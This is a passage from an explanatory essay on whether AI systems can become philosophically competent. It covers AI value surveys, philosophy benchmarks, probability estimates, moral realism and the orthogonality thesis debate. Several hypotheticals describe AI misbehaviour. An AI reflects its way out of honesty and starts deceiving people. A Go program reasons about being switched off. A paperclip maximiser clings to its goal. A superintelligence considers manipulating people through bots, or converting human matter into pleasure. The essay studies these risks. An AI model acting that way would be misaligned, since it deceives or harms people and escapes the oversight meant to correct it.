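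Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that a life in one country was worth several in another, a view that almost nobody would defend and its developers presumably didn't intend. This is a mild, real-life version of the coherent Caligula. As models became more capable, their preferences became more consistent but not obviously better.

Critics doubt that the preferences were real. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that models' answers to questions about values can change a lot when a survey presents the questions slightly differently. Forced choices are also a problem, because a model that regards two lives as equal still has to name one, and any slight tendency in how it chooses will look like a preference. If it picks one option 55 percent of the time, a researcher who asks often enough will find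 a clear ranking where there is hardly any difference.

The criticism weakens the claim that AIs have values of their own, but the lesson about coherence still holds. If the preferences are real, greater capability made them more coherent without making them decent. If they are partly a product of the questions, models can give coherent answers even when they have few real preferences.

### Why might philosophy lag behind?

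AIs are near human level at describing philosophical positions, somewhat worse at judging arguments, and unproven at finding new ideas. In mathematics, by contrast, they have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This difference has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Developers may have given AIs too little to learn from in philosophy, people may be unable to recognise how good AIs are at it, or AIs may lack an ability that philosophy requires.

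If AIs are weak at philosophy because they lack a training signal, they should improve quickly wherever someone supplies one. At present, an AI training on mathematics is told whether each proof it tries is correct, but it gets no such feedback when it writes about free will. This explanation fits the finding that extended reasoning barely helped models judge critiques. Better performance in formal areas of philosophy, where a computer can check part of the work, would also fit it.

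Some researchers have tried to create a training signal by having an AI grade itself. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a small model wrote eight moral arguments in answer to each prompt and compared all 28 pairs in both orders. If its preference depended on which argument it read first, the pair counted as a tie, so the model was not rewarded for an order effect like the one that swayed philosophers in the boxcar experiments. The model then learned to write more like the winners. Yet according to the paper's full title, this training makes language models "decisive but pliable". Giving way under pressure is a flaw in a philosopher, and the method cannot correct a model that consistently prefers bad arguments. A larger model might do better, but it would have the same problem.

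If evaluation is the obstacle, AIs may already be better at philosophy than people think. The blind ratings in the study of 16 philosophers are some evidence for this. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* provides more. It found that the same responses met human-written marking criteria less often than model-written criteria that made the same moral points, so an AI can lose marks because of how a criterion is worded.

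Weak grading also slows progress. Suppose one AI always writes better essays than another, but graders pick the better essay only 60 percent of the time. After 100 comparisons, the better AI would have about 60 wins, two standard deviations above an even split. It would therefore take roughly 100 comparisons to tell the two apart with much confidence, whereas in mathematics one correct proof of an open problem is enough.

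Readers have also lost a useful clue to quality. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that readers have more reason to take a result seriously when a respected colleague has struggled to find the right words for it than when the colleague has merely approved an AI's text. Weinberg's *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (2026) notes that some journals are now receiving large numbers of AI-generated submissions. An original paper among them could easily go unnoticed.

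If AIs lack an ability that philosophy requires, better training signals and blind grading would not close the gap. The mistake about Aunt Dahlia is weak evidence of such a lack, because people make similar mistakes and newer models make fewer. AIs have also steadily improved at judging critiques, which is evidence that they have the ability needed to recognise a good argument. This improvement is weaker evidence about originality or a sense of what matters, which nobody has measured well.

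At present, the lack of training signal explains the most with the fewest assumptions. It accounts for the gap between AI performance in mathematics and in philosophy, and for why extra reasoning has not helped with critiques. But it overlaps with the other explanations. Poor evaluation is one reason the training signal is weak, because developers can reward good philosophy only if someone can recognise it. And if no amount of text or feedback could teach a mind which moral starting points are right, lacking the signal would be the same as lacking the ability.

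### Could AI drive philosophical research anyway?

Strohmaier thinks AI will drive much of philosophy even without becoming much more original, because philosophical questions depend on each other. Someone working on the nature of time may need results from the study of language, theories of knowledge and physics, and no one can read all of that work. AIs could formalise thousands of published theories, look for contradictions between them and search for counterexamples. The more computing power philosophers could pay for, the more they would find, so philosophy would come to need a lot of money.

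He expects the best results in decision theory, formal theories of knowledge and metaphysical theories with explicit axioms, where computers can check some of the work. In other areas, he thinks AIs could explore far more combinations of judgments than people could, and so at least establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium".

Weinberg similarly argues that some philosophical problems can be solved, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a principle is compatible with a judgment. Most solutions philosophers offer are conditional: if you accept these premises, you should accept this conclusion. Weinberg expects AIs to be very good at finding such conditionals.

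This is plausible, and it is also what we would expect if AIs reason as we do but don't necessarily have the right starting points. An AI might discover that ten popular beliefs about free will cannot all be true, but philosophers would still have to decide which to give up.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype that investigates sources, develops arguments, looks for objections and keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on them. It already processes about two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. It checks formalised arguments in the proof-checking language Lean, which can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true. The developers do not yet have an agreed standard for when the system's philosophy counts as a success, and Clay is asking philosophers to help work one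 out.

Wei Dai looks at the same trends and worries about the order in which abilities arrive. An interview with Forethought discusses whether AIs' wisdom, meaning their philosophical and strategic competence, will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. The record so far partly supports the worry. AIs could settle open mathematical problems before they could reliably identify the flaw in the argument about Aunt Dahlia. But they have been improving at both, and a lag is dangerous only if people give AIs power over questions that the AIs are not yet wise enough to handle, or if the AIs persuade people to accept bad answers.

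### What probability do people give to success?

Few people have put a number on how likely philosophically competent AI is, and those who have were estimating different things. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60 percent probability that AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly are possible in principle. This estimate covers deliberate efforts and has no deadline, so it is not a forecast of what will happen. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs that fell short of the right answers would probably still be closer to them than humans are.

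A commenter replying to Cotton-Barratt in 2024 gave a 30 or 40 percent chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent without its developers trying hard to make it so. The estimate assumes intent alignment, that is, that the AI is trying to do what people want. The commenter counted an AI as competent if it would not cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. The commenter was doubtful partly because OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had improved far more in subjects with clear right answers, such as calculus and chemistry, than in free-response writing.

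The same commenter cited a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI philosophical competence will be "solved" five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can. At the time, forecasters gave this a 27 percent chance.

| Estimate | What it is a probability of | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | People could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions | Nothing about when, or whether anyone will do it |
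| 30 to 40 percent | A superintelligence avoids causing an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy, without special effort by its developers | The AI is trying to do what people want |
| 27 percent (in 2024) | AI philosophical competence is "solved" within five years of artificial general intelligence | Artificial general intelligence arrives |

One person could consistently accept all of these estimates, even though they seem to come from an optimist and two pessimists, because something can be possible to build in principle and still be unlikely to happen by default. The commenter's standard is also easier to meet in one way, since an AI that was unsure about most moral questions could avoid catastrophe by being cautious, without ever finding the right answers. The commenter's figure assumes intent alignment, so the chance of getting both alignment and competence is lower. Someone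 who gave intent alignment a 70 percent chance would put the chance of an AI that was both aligned and competent by default at 21 to 28 percent.

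## Does the answer change if some philosophical questions have no objective answer?

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60 percent chance that people could build AIs that get moral questions right, and this estimate depends on what makes an answer right. Moral realists think a right answer states a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Some anti-realists think a moral claim is true if people would endorse it after careful reflection, while others think there are no moral truths. An AI would need different abilities to count as competent under each view.

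### Experimenting on pigs

One of Carlsmith's examples is whether people may use pigs in medical experiments. Suppose researchers want to test a heart valve on 100 pigs. The pigs will suffer and die, and the valve will probably save 1,000 people. A superintelligence could estimate much better than people can how much the pigs would suffer, whether the valve would work and whether a computer simulation could replace the animals. Realists and anti-realists could all accept these estimates, but they disagree about what the superintelligence would still have to find out.

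If realism is true, there is a fact about how much a pig's suffering counts against a person's life, and everybody could be wrong about it. The AI needs some way to discover that fact. It could notice that many people who approve of the experiment would be horrified if the animals were dogs, but they could become consistent either by protecting pigs or by allowing experiments on dogs. It could consult what people have written about pigs, but most of those people ate pigs, which may have biased their views. If Street is right that evolved values would match independent moral truths only by luck, an AI that learned its values from people would have the same problem.

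If moral truth depends on reflection, the AI has to work out what people would think of the experiment if they knew the facts and had considered the arguments carefully. This is a fact about people, but it is hard to discover because nobody has reflected that well. Everyone alive could still be wrong about pigs, because their opinions might change after such reflection.

If there is no moral truth, the AI can still correct people who think pigs feel no pain or who contradict themselves. But two AIs that made no such mistakes could give opposite verdicts on the experiment, and neither would be wrong. Philosophical competence could then only mean reasoning in a way that somebody endorses. An animal rights group and a hospital might each consider a different AI the better philosopher. General intelligence might let an AI reason in either group's way, but it could not determine which group the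 AI should satisfy.

A person can be a realist about some philosophical questions and not others. Whether the past exists hardly seems to depend on what anyone would endorse. Anti-realism is more tempting for Newcomb's problem, where both sides agree about what each choice causes and what it is evidence of. If there is no further fact about which choice is rational, the long disagreement among decision theorists is not a sign that one side lacks some ability.

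People might hope that a superintelligence would tell them where realism is true. One reader of Bentham's Bulldog's article predicted that it would reject moral realism, and that philosophers like the author would refuse to believe it. People can easily imagine that a superintelligence would share their own opinions. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers notes that the AI researcher Murray Shanahan described superintelligent beings who seemed to hold the philosophical views Shanahan liked best. Chalmers jokes that, by the same reasoning, they will certainly be dualists, who think, as he does, that the mind is not wholly physical. He thinks it more likely that they will have insights nobody has anticipated.

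### Turning ethics into prediction

Bentham's Bulldog argues that AIs would find moral truths more easily if those truths depended on human attitudes, because people can check predictions about what they would care about in other circumstances. For example, developers could ask 1,000 people about the experiment on pigs, have an AI predict their opinions after a month of visiting laboratories, meeting patients and reading both sides, and then ask them again when the month ends. Thousands of such tests would give ethics the feedback it otherwise lacks, and a superintelligence should become very good at them. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended theories of this general kind, which they called ideal preference theories, as a promising basis for machine ethics.

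But people can only check the results of reflection that somebody has actually done, and nobody has learned every relevant fact and considered every argument. The AI would have to extrapolate from months of reflection to something like centuries of it.

There is a worse difficulty, which would remain even if the AI's predictions were perfect. Different ways of reflecting may lead to different answers. Suppose the AI correctly predicts the following results:

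| How people would reflect for a year | Would approve of the experiment | Would say theirs was the better way to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the arguments alone | 35 percent | 70 percent |
| Debating in groups | 65 percent | 70 percent |

Asking people which method they would endorse on reflection doesn't help, because each method is the most popular among those who have used it. Someone has to choose a method before the AI can make the relevant prediction, and that choice is philosophical. Even after that choice, about a third of people would disagree with the majority, so someone would also have to decide whether the majority's view counts as the truth. These problems disappear if every reasonable method gives nearly everyone the same answer, which may be true of torturing people for fun, but there is less reason to expect such agreement about pigs.

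Wei Dai is pessimistic about relying on reflection. Dai doubts that people could organise public debate so that better arguments win over time, because people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. Dai also thinks that most people lack both the raw mental ability and a good enough philosophical tradition to improve their values through reflection. Dai suggests that to solve this, someone would have to discover the right way to reflect and explain it so convincingly that everyone agreed.

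In an interview with Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog leans towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, but expects the two to converge eventually. If they do, the choice matters much less. But they will converge only if human values are a good enough starting point for reflection to lead to the truth, and Street doubts that they are.

### Philosophy that humans would endorse

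Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, tries to say what people need from AIs without assuming that philosophical questions have objective answers. On Carlsmith's account, one of the main things philosophers do is extend concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when they ask whether someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock "knows" the time. This is similar to what AI researchers call out-of-distribution generalization, in which a system has to act in situations unlike those it learned from. Advanced AIs will often be in such situations. For instance, people developed their idea of honesty by dealing with other people, who couldn't predict exactly how a listener would react to every possible sentence, as an advanced AI might.

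Carlsmith suggests that there may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts to pigs. People may still care very much that an AI extends them as they would, even though their way of doing so is complicated, particular to humans and hard to describe. Teaching an AI philosophy would then be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics. In a footnote, Carlsmith takes this idea beyond ethics. As science changes our picture of the world, there may be no true answer to whether some of our old concepts still apply. It may depend partly on whether we are inclined to keep using them.

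Carlsmith expects the capability for human-like philosophy to come by default because a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at everything. This argument is weak because a definition can't show what the systems people build will be like. A better reason to expect the capability is that an AI can learn how humans think from their writing, though it may do so later than people need it to.

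Carlsmith thinks the harder part is the disposition to do philosophy in the human way. An AI might know where people would draw the line between persuasion and manipulation, and still draw its own line somewhere else. If there is one natural way to reason about whether a bridge is safe, an AI will probably pick it up while learning engineering, but that training gives it no reason to adopt the human way of reasoning about ethics if that is only one of many. Reflection could also undo a good disposition. Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, thinks about it further, decides that other things matter more and begins deceiving people. A moral realist would have to ask whether the AI had discovered something. If there is no moral truth, the AI has made neither a discovery nor a mistake, but people would still have good reason to stop it.

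Carlsmith doesn't think AIs have to get all of philosophy right to be safe. People already make philosophical mistakes constantly, and society still functions. An AI does not need a subtle theory to recognise that killing everyone is unacceptable, and when it is unsure it can often ask. It could even have a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still be honest wherever it matters. People could leave some difficult questions, such as how to settle space, until they had safe AIs to help.

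They cannot put off the question of manipulation in the same way, because the AIs helping them would already be able to manipulate them. Brainwashing is obviously manipulation, but people haven't worked out when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. A superintelligence might have to decide whether it would be fair to influence people through a million bots that all talk to one another. It might have no time to ask those people, or no way to make them understand the question.

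In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai objected that it doesn't take the difficulties seriously enough. By the time AIs are better than people at most things, it could be too late to stop and fix their philosophy. They might also seem competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy. Since there is no single human philosophy to copy, developers could impose their own tradition on everyone else without consent, or try to reproduce the whole range of human traditions, including the bad ones. Dai finds neither option acceptable. A follow-up comment mentions a narrow way out, in which the AIs themselves realise that they are bad at philosophy and see why this is a reason to pause. That requires less ability than being good at philosophy, but the commenter expects AIs to lack it too.

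The objection about traditions seems the most serious, because it would apply even if the training worked perfectly. Carlsmith acknowledges that people might endorse different ways of doing philosophy. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should use to that of whose goals it should serve, which identifies the problem but doesn't solve it.

Another commenter pointed out that the human-like philosophies include the worldview of the Aztecs, who practised human sacrifice. The commenter proposed instead judging a philosophy partly by whether a society that followed it would lose out to others in the long run. This feedback wouldn't depend on human graders, but a society can be both cruel and successful. Anthony DiGiovanni warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy. Some philosophers think that method is a mistake, and an AI with it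 built in might never be able to consider whether they are right.

### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The distinction between capability and disposition resembles an older one between intelligence and goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. A superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

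The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for treating it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. The thesis also differs from the claim that intelligence brings no moral knowledge. An AI might sincerely want to do what is right but be bad at ethics, and harm pigs because it wrongly believed that only creatures with language matter. The sand-counter, by contrast, might understand ethics perfectly and win every argument about pigs, but ignore all of it because pigs make no difference to the count. So the orthogonality thesis could be true even if every superintelligence were an excellent philosopher.

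The two claims become connected if moral knowledge can motivate people by itself. Hume thought no belief could move anyone to act without a desire. That supports the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override what its moral knowledge moved it to do. Or it might be a superb planner but lack a faculty needed to understand moral facts fully. Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays may be irrational in some sense, but he could still be brilliant at getting what he wants.

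The missing-faculty defence assumes that intelligence does not automatically bring philosophical competence. If it did, and anyone who understood ethics felt some pull to act on it, Bostrom would have to rely on the possibility that a stronger desire could outweigh that pull.

### Would a fully rational agent be moral?

Kant held that a fully rational agent would be moved by morality, and in 2010 David Chalmers considered what this would mean for AI. If greater intelligence brings greater rationality, and greater rationality brings better values, then rapid growth in machine intelligence would also produce rapid growth in morality. People would have less control over the values of later AIs, which might reject the values their designers chose. But those AIs might also have better values than their designers.

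Chalmers also listed ways this could fail. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant's kind of rationality may already include morality, so a brilliant engineer could lack it. Intelligence might also affect values without improving them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume. He thought some AIs could certainly have goals independent of their reasoning, but he did not find it obvious that all AIs would, or that humans do. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) adds that even if Kant was right about rational agents with conscious goals and values, a machine could be extremely good at getting results without being such an agent.

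Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people use the orthogonality thesis to argue that AI could destroy humanity. They set out the argument as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI is a risk to humanity's existence.

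They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like a human's but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. A person with general intelligence can step back from a goal. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

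Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays the board game Go to challenge the view that instrumental intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. The program is harmless as long as it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it has to think more widely and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that could realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

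Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that such a system could consider the idea that some things matter more than winning at Go and reject it. Greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to accept true claims but less likely to accept false ones, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, so it matters whether the idea is true. If "matter" means mattering to the program, it is false. Similarly, an AI that wants only paperclips could ask whether it should protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, so it would nearly always keep its goal.

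Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI orders the paperclip-maker to adopt the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the paperclip-maker agrees, the powerful AI will make 10¹⁷ paperclips and look after them forever. If it refuses, the powerful AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The paperclip-maker would agree because that leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that the threat works if the paperclip-maker follows causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not if it follows functional decision theory, a newer theory that its supporters designed partly to resist blackmail. An AI's view on a disputed philosophical question could therefore determine whether it kept its goal.

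Müller and Cannon are right that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but, as Häggström replies, thinking about a goal isn't a reason to give it up. His reply works best for an AI with one precise, fixed goal. An AI with many vague and conflicting goals would have more to reflect on, and it is less clear what would happen if it did.

Müller and Cannon also consider the possibility that no goal is better than any other. If so, they think, people who warn about AI could not even discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström, who doubts moral realism, calls this a straw man and reports having such discussions almost daily. He quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who defends a form of anti-realism but is just as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

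Häggström admits that his reply could fail if moral realism is true, but says this would also require that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover the moral truth and that discovering it compels the agent to act on it. Suppose someone gives realism a 60 percent chance, and each of the other two conditions a 60 percent chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that any sufficiently intelligent AI could find an independent moral truth is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent. The chance that it would also have to act on that truth is 0.6³, or about 22 percent.

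Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that reflection might lead AIs to one of a limited number of stable goals. This is one possibility between every superintelligence reaching the same goal and a superintelligence being able to have any goal. In that case, designers could not give an AI whatever values they liked, but they could try to start it close to one of the better stable goals.

Even an AI that found the moral truth and acted on it might be bad for people. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true moral theory is that everyone should maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral AI would turn their matter into something that produces it more efficiently. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested using almost all of the accessible universe to produce pleasure and leaving the Milky Way to people. An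 AI that only tried to do what humans would endorse on reflection would probably leave them more than the Milky Way, whether or not that was morally right.
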